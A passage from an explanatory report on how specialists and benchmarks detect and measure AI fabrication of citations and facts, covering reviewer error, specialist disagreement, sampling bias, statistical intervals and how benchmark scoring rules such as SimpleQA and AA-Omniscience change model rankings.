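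The 53 papers were about 1% of those accepted, but we can't tell from this how often reviewers miss a fabricated citation. If a reviewer caught one, the authors would have corrected it or the conference might have rejected the paper, and either way the case would be missing from the data. The citations came from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, and Ansari alone sorted them into categories.

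*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies nearly 300 papers with fabricated references across six language technology conferences. Most of these papers were accepted. It points to reviewers' limited time and heavy workloads. Reviewers are also judging whether the research is good, which is a different task from probing a model. Like the NASA experts, they seem to find errors mainly in what they set out to check.

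### How much medical training helps

Testing how well people detect errors requires answers whose faults the researchers already know. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEDHALU*, created some by instructing GPT-3.5 to write plausible but faulty answers to health questions. About three-quarters of the answers in their collection had a planted fault. They showed 500 answers to 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one. Three people from each group judged each answer.

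The medically trained group scored 0.70 on macro-F1, and the lay group scored 0.57. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on faulty and sound answers. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because a person who called every answer in the collection faulty would be right 74% of the time.

Training helped, but trained people still missed a good deal. The trained and lay groups both did worst on the often long and personal questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The trained group judged only 59% of the answers to these questions correctly, compared with 51% for the lay group.

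The gap might be wider for specialists, since a general medical degree does not make someone an expert on every drug. Also, many of the planted faults were not fabrications. They included answers that contradicted themselves or failed to address the question, which a careful layperson can notice too.

### Correct answers that specialists marked wrong

Specialists missed the errors described so far. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, report errors that specialists caught. They asked physicists for unpublished calculations from current research, with answers, and collected 50. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less.

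OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search, solved 49 of the problems. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were.

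Even the one remaining failure is debatable. The problem asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the question's wording. None of the other models solved it either.

Many of the physicists had made their problems by changing some details of a calculation in one of their recent papers. This stops a model from looking up the answer, but it also means that no reviewer or reader has checked it. Specialists who ask about unpublished knowledge take the same risk, because they can check the model's answer only against their own memory. Even published answer keys can be wrong, and Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found many faulty ones in physics benchmarks.

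A wrong calculation is not a fabrication, but specialists can make a similar mistake about sources if they conclude that a paper doesn't exist because they have never heard of it. The paper may come from a neighbouring field, or a database may not have indexed it yet. GPTZero's staff had to rule out archival sources and gaps in indexing before calling a citation invented. Davis also searched for the unfamiliar study before challenging ChatGPT about it.

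Even when a source doesn't exist, the model may not have invented it. Ansari traced one of the 100 NeurIPS citations to an early version of another paper, which contained the same false reference. The model probably learned the error from a text like that one.

### Why better models make false alarms more common

Mistaken rejections become a larger share of all rejections as models improve. Suppose a specialist rejects 90% of a model's wrong answers and, by mistake, 2% of its correct ones. This is what would happen with 100 answers from a weak model and 100 from a strong one:

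| Wrong answers out of 100 | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 52% |

The specialist is equally careful in both cases, but more than half of the strong model's apparent errors are actually the specialist's mistakes. Something similar happened with Astra, which had one confirmed failure and several apparent failures that were not real.

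Rechecking every rejection is therefore increasingly worthwhile, but a specialist who rechecks only rejections can only raise the model's score. Some of the answers they accepted will also be wrong. This matters less for Chandra and colleagues, because a wrong answer is very unlikely to match a long number by chance. When answers are paragraphs, a specialist should also recheck a sample of the accepted ones.

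The physicists could also check their calculations line by line to see who was right. A specialist in a less formal subject can't do that, and a fluent answer might persuade them to drop a correct objection. Looking up the disputed point before rereading the model's argument reduces that risk.

### How often specialists disagree

Only one person judged each answer in the second phase of the NASA study, so agreement between experts can't be measured. The experts clearly had different standards, though. Some wanted full technical detail, which others criticised as wordy, and some valued admissions of uncertainty, which others found frustrating.

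Medicine has better figures. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on OpenAI's HealthBench. Physicians, usually two per case, judged whether a chatbot's answer met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Agreement in 77.5% of cases sounds high, but chance would account for much of it. The physicians decided that the criterion was met in 77% of their judgements. Two people who answered at random in that proportion would agree this often:

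0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

If each case is treated as having two judges, which is nearly true, the agreement beyond chance is:

(0.775 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.36 is fairly low. HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, apparently using another measure.

Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the rate of disagreement hardly changed when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers. The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation, and the rest came from the particular case or from chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

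Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A specialist can therefore reduce disagreement by including relevant details in the question, such as the patient's age or the country whose law applies. The reduction will be small, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

Agarwal and colleagues report a much higher agreement figure for their medically trained group, 0.83 on a similar scale. But this figure measures how well the group's verdicts matched the faults GPT-3.5 was instructed to insert, not how well its members agreed with each other. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's accuracy, which ranged from 59% to 81%.

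None of these figures covers fabrication alone. Specialists should agree more about whether an article exists, which they can look up, than about whether a chatbot should have told someone to go to hospital. They will probably still disagree about cases where the model exaggerates the findings of a real article.

### Shorter checklists

Checklists can make specialists more consistent as well as more observant. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) cites an experiment in which four instructors marked the same 20 answers to physics questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.88 when they gave each answer an overall grade and 0.94 when they used a checklist. For middling answers, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.89. The experiment was small and used students' answers rather than a model's, but the HealthBench physicians also disagreed most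 about middling answers.

Length is the main drawback. The NASA experts found their checklist tiring, and it had 31 questions in its published form or 34 according to the text. Someone looking only for fabrications could manage with five:

- Does every cited source exist?
- Do the authors, title, journal, year and identifier all belong to that source?
- Does the source support the claim?
- Are the numbers, quotations and page references really in it?
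- If the model says that information is missing, is it?

A specialist who can't check every answer this way could start with the riskier questions. In the NASA study, when questions asked for a critique of the research, the team classed 15% of the errors in the answers as hallucinations. The share was 14% when questions asked the system to confirm a fact. These shares are only a rough guide because they leave out any fabrications that nobody noticed.

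### Blind grading

In blind grading, specialists don't know which model wrote an answer. This matters because they already have expectations about models. Six of the ten NASA experts compared the system with commercial chatbots they had used, and one explained its behaviour by saying "it wants to please". Such expectations may lead a specialist to reject a surprising but correct answer from a model they distrust, or to accept a doubtful reference from one they admire.

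A colleague can collect the answers, remove the models' names and shuffle the order. Ideally, the colleague also removes signs of a model's usual layout, which may have helped Guo and colleagues' panel recognise NotebookLM. A second specialist who reviews a disputed answer should not know the first specialist's verdict or whether the answer matched the key.

Blind grading reduces bias but doesn't make graders more attentive. An expert who never looks up references will miss a false one whether or not they know who wrote the text.

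### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can correct both kinds of mistake, but only if the reviewers check different things or at least look carefully. Three to five experts read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers, and the invented citations still got through. Making one person solely responsible for the references may work better than asking three people to judge the whole answer.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 fabrications and the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 6 of the first one's 12, or half, which suggests that they find about half of all the fabrications. Their 10 would then be half of the total:

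12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 16 different fabrications, so about four remain.

The estimate assumes that the two reviewers find fabrications independently. This is optimistic, because specialists tend to miss the same things. If neither reviewer opens the cited sources, they may agree on every error they find and miss all the false references, and the formula would then put the number of missed errors at zero.

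To measure how many fabrications a reviewer misses, someone else can add, say, ten false references to a set of real answers and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only three, their report of no fabrications in the other answers is very weak evidence that there are none. The false references should resemble the ones the model makes up, with plausible titles and real journals, because a reviewer who catches "John Smith and Jane Doe" may still miss familiar names attached to the wrong paper.

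## Can specialists' questions show how often a model fabricates?

Even a specialist who catches every fabrication learns the rate only for the answers they read. One invented article proves that a model can fabricate, but showing that it fabricates 5% of the time requires a defined set of questions, a fair sample from that set, and a unit to count, such as the answer or the reference.

Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the questions. He asked ten models for references in four fields and searched three databases for the 69,557 references they gave. Overall, about 42% had no confirmed match. When he raised the same topics without asking for references, his software found no references, and so no fabricated ones, in 3,030 responses. Wording also mattered. Requests for "recent and influential" work had a failure rate of 74%, compared with 55%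 for "seminal and foundational" work. Both rates are well above 42%, so they must describe only part of the data.

The true fabrication rates are probably lower than these percentages. Naser counted partial matches as failures, but when a model with web search rechecked 75 of them, it found that 71 were real. It also found 8 real papers among 75 references that had no match.

### How the sample becomes biased

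The people who volunteer to test a model may not be typical of their profession. Someone who has just caught an invented reference has a reason to write about it, while an enthusiast may want to show what the model can do. Peskoff and Stewart recruited ten of their own contacts, who took part without pay. Seven of the ten would recommend the chatbots for general questions about their field. Peskoff and Stewart warn that their figures might change with a larger or more representative group, though it is hard to say in which direction.

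The questions that come to mind are another problem, because specialists tend to think of what they find interesting or difficult. Suppose 90% of the questions people ask in a field are routine, and a model fabricates in 2% of its answers to them. The other 10% are obscure, and it fabricates in 32% of those answers. The overall rate is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

If half of a specialist's questions are obscure, the expected result is more than three times as high:

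0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%

A specialist can correct for this by reporting the two rates separately and weighting them by how often people ask each kind of question. That requires a record of what people ask, such as a library's enquiry log.

Some specialists keep asking until something fails. If a model fabricates in 5% of its answers, the chance of at least one fabrication in 20 independent questions is:

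1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A specialist who keeps asking questions until the model fabricates will probably find a fabrication even if the model is fairly reliable. Stopping at the first one also distorts the rate. If a model fabricates in 5% of its answers, one specialist in 20 will see a fabrication in the very first answer and could report a rate of 100%. If many specialists each stop at their first fabrication and divide one by the number of questions they asked, their results will average about 16%. Specialists can avoid this by choosing the number of questions beforehand and asking all of them. Searching for failures is still a good way to find hard questions, and the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam uses questions that leading models had failed.

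Selective sharing adds to the distortion. If 100 specialists each ask 20 questions and the model fabricates in 5% of its answers, about 64 of them will see at least one fabrication. Even if those 64 publish all their answers, the published rate will be about 7.8%, because the 36 who saw no fabrication didn't publish. If specialists post only their most striking example, readers can't calculate a rate at all. Lin published his whole conversation, which at least lets readers see the answers that were right.

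Finally, specialists often test an old or free model. Peskoff and Stewart used free chatbots from early 2023, and people still cite results like theirs long after the models have changed. A newer model may do better or worse. In Naser's audit, the failure rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### How much ten answers can show

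Suppose a specialist avoids all these problems and draws the questions at random. Chance still leaves a wide range of possible rates. These are 95% intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples:

| Fabrications found | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 in 10 answers | 7–65% |
| 30 in 100 answers | 21–40% |
| None in 10 answers | 0–26% |
| None in 100 answers | 0–3% |

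The last two ranges are one-sided, since a rate can't be below zero. Their upper limit is 26% because at that rate the chance of ten clean answers is only 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even smaller. To show by the same standard that a model fabricates in less than 1% of its answers, a specialist would need 299 answers with no fabrications.

A sample this small is also weak evidence that one model fabricates more than another. Suppose one model fabricates in three of ten answers and another in none. If the two were equally reliable, all three fabrications would still fall on the same model about 21% of the time.

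Adding experts helps less than the number of answers suggests, because questions from the same expert tend to resemble one another. They come from one field, and the same person marks the answers. Statisticians measure this resemblance as a correlation, where 0 means that two answers from the same expert are no more alike than answers from different experts. With ten experts, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 answers carry as much information as this many independent ones:

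100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

An observed rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, rather than 9. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, but it shows why recruiting more experts is better than asking each one for more questions. At that correlation, ten experts with 100 questions each would supply the equivalent of only 48 independent answers, compared with 100 from a hundred experts with one question each.

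Peskoff and Stewart allowed for this resemblance by resampling whole experts instead of single answers when they calculated their intervals, but ten experts are few for that method. Repeated runs need the same care. If an oncologist asks three questions five times each, the 15 answers show how consistent the model is but still cover only three questions.

None of these calculations can correct a biased choice of questions. A specialist who asks many obscure questions could get a very precise estimate of how often the model fabricates on obscure questions, but not of how often it fabricates in general.

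### BeQu and the choice of questions

Nobody has a list of all possible questions from which to draw a random sample. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) sampled subjects instead. They argue that ordinary benchmarks have an "availability bias" because they measure only the knowledge somebody thought to ask about. For their benchmark, BeQu, they ask the model to write everything it can about Martin Luther King, for example, rather than asking when he was born.

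They drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, after excluding short articles and subjects that a language model classified as ambiguous, uninformative or otherwise unsuitable. To keep costs down, they used 500 of these for the main comparison. Each model had to describe each subject in short three-part statements, such as "Robbie Ryan, birth date, 1977", or return an empty list if it had no information about it.

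Giordano and Razniewski checked the statements against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A model grader labelled each one as supported, contradicted or neither. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources supported. Recall is the share of facts in the sources that the model's statements covered. These are the results as percentages, averaged over five runs and ordered by a score that combines precision and recall:

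| Model | Precision | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 4.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 2.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 4.1 | 34.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.8 | 5.9 | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2 | 7.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 59.6 | 5.9 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 46.9 | 7.6 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5 | 7.4 | 24.6 |
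| GPT-5 Mini | 61.2 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.2 | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.3 | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7 | 8.0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 33.1 | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.3 | 10.2 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.7 | 10.8 | 5.6 |

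No model had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5 Nano had the best precision but covered less than a tenth of the facts, so a model can look reliable in this test by stating little.

A model's fabrication rate could be far below its share of unsupported statements (100% minus precision). For GPT-5.4, the sources failed to support about 33% of statements but contradicted only 5%. The other 28% could include fabrications, since web pages rarely deny a detail that nobody else has claimed, but it could also include true statements. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, but the passages mentioned only Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. Many of the contradicted statements were wrong dates or nationalities for real people, which are mistakes rather than inventions.

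The test with invented subjects comes closer to measuring fabrication. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 names, such as "Valdora Strait", for which the right response was an empty list:

| Model | Invented subjects described | Statements about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

Llama 4 Scout fabricated on the most subjects and DeepSeek made the most fabricated statements, so which model appears to fabricate more depends on whether subjects or statements are counted. A model could also make a reasonable guess about a few of the names, such as "iPhone 19 Pro".

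The results also depended on reasoning effort and on how many facts the prompt suggested. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 left 15 of the 500 subjects blank instead of 90. Its recall rose from 17% to 31%, but its precision fell from 71% to 54%. DeepSeek's precision was 56% when the prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for well-known subjects and one for obscure ones, but about 31–36% when it suggested much longer lists.

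Giordano and Razniewski acknowledge that they measure knowledge only against the documents they collected. Twenty web pages contained 41% of the information they found in 200, so some unsupported statements were probably true. The grader agreed with human judgements 83% of the time in a small check. They also note that companies can change or withdraw commercial models, which would prevent anyone from repeating the tests.

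BeQu reduces the bias from the questioner's choice of questions but lets the model choose what to say. A model may leave out a detail it is unsure of, then invent it when a user asks for it directly. BeQu also excludes subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, as does the closed-book part of FACTS. A specialist could still borrow the sampling method. For example, an oncologist might draw 50 trials at random from a registry, ask the model to describe each one, and then ask for a specific detail, such as the drugs used. The resulting rate would apply to the trials in that registry.

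### Does failure in one field predict failure in another?

A model that is weak in one field is often weak in others, so a failure in one is some evidence of weakness in the rest. In BeQu, DeepSeek V3.2 had a better combined score than Llama 4 Scout in all ten subject categories, which included events, plants and works of art. GPT-5.4 beat DeepSeek in eight of the ten.

Among leading models, there is weaker evidence that results in one specialty predict results in another. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models without search on 6,000 difficult questions. Each model's score was its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so guessing could lower it. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and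 mathematics. A lawyer's test would therefore have been a poor guide for an engineer choosing between these models. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

Low scores can also have different causes. In BeQu, GPT-5.4 had its lowest combined score on people, mainly because it said too little. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people. The statements it did make about people were supported 69% of the time, compared with 58% for events, where its combined score was highest.

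The type of task may matter as much as the field. Jackson and colleagues asked short factual questions and told the models that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did not know the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 26% of the time, one of the lower rates. But when Naser asked ten models for references, it had the highest failure rate, producing references that Naser could not confirm. The two studies also used different prompts, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

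*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports experiments in which the neurons, or individual computing units, that predicted hallucination in one field differed from those that predicted it in another. This suggests that the differences between fields don't come only from how researchers write the questions. But a model could use different neurons in medicine and law and still fabricate equally often in both, so a doctor can't use the finding to estimate how often the model fabricates in legal answers.

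Measuring these differences takes far more questions than a specialist normally asks. Jackson and colleagues publicly released 600 of their questions, an average of 100 per field, but warn that the set is too small for reliable results in any one field.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

People who find fabrications in their own field still have to decide how far to trust the model in other fields. The novelist Michael Crichton described a similar problem with newspapers in a 2002 talk. A reader sees that an article on a subject they know well is full of errors, then turns the page and believes the article on foreign affairs. Crichton called this the "Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect" after a physicist with whom he had once discussed it.

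Crichton contrasted this with everyday life, where people soon stop believing someone who repeatedly lies to them. He also cited the legal doctrine *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, under which a witness who is untruthful about one thing is untruthful about everything. He gave no data and had said at the start that he would speak "without any factual support".

Jim Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, applies the idea to chatbots. A user finds several errors in an answer, then opens a new chat and trusts the next answer as if nothing had happened. This, too, is opinion without data. The comparison is appealing because the same model answers every question, whereas different journalists write different pages of a newspaper. But a model can be much more accurate in one field than another, so some of the renewed trust may be justified.

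The experiments so far offer little support for complete amnesia, in which people's estimates of an AI's accuracy would not carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed for each task. If a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

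Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as a bias because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. Crichton thought starting afresh was the mistake. The better choice depends on how closely the AI's accuracy on one task follows its accuracy on another. The researchers fixed each accuracy in advance in the experiment, but BeQu's results suggest that some carry-over is reasonable with real models.

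Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, comes closer to Crichton's idea by comparing familiar and unfamiliar topics. He gave 118 students multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, along with advice from a GPT model, and measured how far they moved towards the advice. A student who raised their confidence in the advised answer from 40% to 70% had covered half the distance to certainty, so they gave the advice a weight of 50%. Students gave the advice about 6 percentage points more weight on topics they felt uncomfortable with.

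Relying more on advice when you know less is often sensible, even if it looks like Gell-Mann amnesia. The students hadn't forgotten the advice's record, since they gave it more weight if earlier advice had been accurate, even though the questions came from different subjects in random order. On average, they trusted it too little and would have scored better by following it more often.

Other research suggests that people do generalise about AI, but badly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which people could predict another person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but did poorly when they tried the same with a language model.

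Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 judgements about how one answer affects people's expectations of another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change what people expected of the second. Many of the pairs had little in common, and a correct answer about a sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Expectations changed more often after a wrong answer. The statistical model the researchers built from the judgements put the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

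None of these experiments tested specialists who had found fabrications in their own field. A direct test could randomly split historians into two groups, giving one group answers with invented sources and the other accurate answers, all about their own period. Both groups would then rate the same medical answers, immediately and again a week later. If the historians who saw the invented sources were more sceptical than the other group at first but not a week later, that would be evidence of amnesia.

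## Do specialists' findings agree with crowd-sourced benchmarks?

Specialists and crowds agree on some chatbot weaknesses, such as fluent answers with poor sources. But which model ranks as most reliable often varies from test to test, largely because tests score wrong answers and abstentions differently.

Crowd-sourcing can mean hiring workers to write questions or grade answers, asking a website's users to vote for the better of two answers, or collecting difficult questions from hundreds of specialists.

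### Hired graders and specialists in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four search engines that write their own answers and cite web pages. In February and March 2023, they gave each engine the same 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, questions from Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

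Thirty-four graders were hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, after a trial in which each candidate judged five answers. The graders rated each answer's fluency and usefulness out of 5, then opened the cited pages to check whether they supported each sentence. Grading an answer with citations took about four minutes.

| Engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence |
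|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

On average, 51.5% of sentences had full support, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Peskoff and Stewart's summary of the audit reverses the second figure, treating it as the share of citations that failed.

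YouChat had the highest ratings for fluency and usefulness but the worst citations. Peskoff and Stewart's ten specialists, who graded it between January and May of the same year, also found that it was coherent but cited few sources. None of them would recommend it for professional use.

This agreement doesn't extend to accuracy, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask their graders whether the answers were true. A true sentence failed if it had no citation, and a false one passed if the cited page contained the same false claim, so a faithful summary of the bixonimania preprints would have passed.

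The graders' narrow task also had an advantage, because a grader opening every citation would have had to record the untraceable article in YouChat's reply to the neuroscientist.

In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) count an unqualified statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified, and "unverified" includes true statements without an adequate source. Liu and colleagues' results would look much worse under this definition, because nearly half the sentences in the audit could qualify as hallucinations, though many may be true.

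Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between the usefulness of an engine's answers and the accuracy of its citations, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They calculated it from only four engines, and with so few, two unrelated measures would have a correlation at least this strong about 4% of the time.

They attribute this to some engines copying closely from sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

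Peskoff and Stewart found that accuracy tended to rise with coherence and conciseness, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding. The findings can both be true, because Liu and colleagues measured citation quality and compared the averages of whole engines, whereas Peskoff and Stewart measured accuracy and, with only two chatbots, must have compared individual answers.

Specialists can find badly sourced answers appealing too, such as those GPT-4 wrote from memory in Malaviya and colleagues' study.

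### SimpleQA and its revision

OpenAI hired workers to write questions rather than grade answers for a test called SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

Each question's writer had to supply a single answer that would not change over time and a web page that supported it. The writer then read four answers from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second worker answered the question independently, and OpenAI discarded it if the two workers disagreed.

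As a further check, a third worker answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the mismatches to real faults in the test, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. In one case, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

This procedure replaces a specialist's memory with two people who can look things up, so it works only for facts on public web pages. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

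Wei and colleagues rank models by an F-score, which combines C, the percentage of all questions a model gets right, with A, the percentage it gets right among those it attempts:

F = 2 × C × A ÷ (C + A)

A simpler score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The two rules give different rankings for the same answers:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
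|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o has the second-best F-score of these four models but ranks last when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. Even Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5% right, scores higher on that measure, because it declined three-quarters of the questions and GPT-4o declined almost none.

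Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for o1-preview the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. Specialists can therefore learn more by repeating a question than by asking a model how sure it is.

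Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's writers had often repeated themselves. The test had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, many of which seem to come from the same worker. Haas and colleagues cut the test to 1,000 questions:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Another question used the same source | 1,231 |
| Close resemblance to another question | 431 |
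| Web publisher restricts AI companies' use of the source | 809 |
| Too many questions with the same topic or type of answer | 637 |
| Ambiguity or conflicting sources | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions were 12% of those remaining at that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The criteria differed somewhat, but the way Haas and colleagues selected questions probably also contributed to the gap. They had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

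Removing and correcting faulty questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing the easiest remaining questions then lowered it to 55.6, which was still the highest score in the published comparison. GPT-5 scored 52.3. Haas and colleagues work at Google, which makes Gemini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on OpenAI's original questions.

Claude Opus 4 came seventh of 13 models with an F-score of 28.3, mainly because it attempted only 35.5% of the questions. If each wrong answer cancelled out a correct one, it would rise to fourth. With search, models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the test is useful only for testing models without search.

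### Scores with a penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. A software agent wrote its questions from authoritative publications and people only reviewed them, so it isn't crowd-sourced. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how much the scoring rule matters.

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model did not get fully right:

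Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but came first with a net score of 4.8 because it guessed less. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36.

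Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing the public questions and those that had become too easy, adding new ones, and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores fell as a result, but *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, all still far above the 2025 record.

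The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models differ:

| Model | Net score | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | About 59% | About 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | About 22% | About 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Its hallucination rate of 69% applies only to the 32% of questions it did not get right, not to all of its answers.

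A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was no better than Fable 5.1's, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A newer model can answer more questions correctly and still be no more reliable by this measure. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). The two models' net scores were level.

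Most errors in these tests are wrong dates, numbers or names for real things, so none of these figures is a fabrication rate. For example, a model might give the heating value of coal coke as 28.0 million Btu per short ton when it is 24.8.

Another weakness of public tests is that developers can tune their models to them. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all its rivals combined. AA-Omniscience shows little sign of this problem. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

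### Votes for the better answer

On the website Arena, a user types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for one or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. A statistical method turns many such votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

Here A and B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

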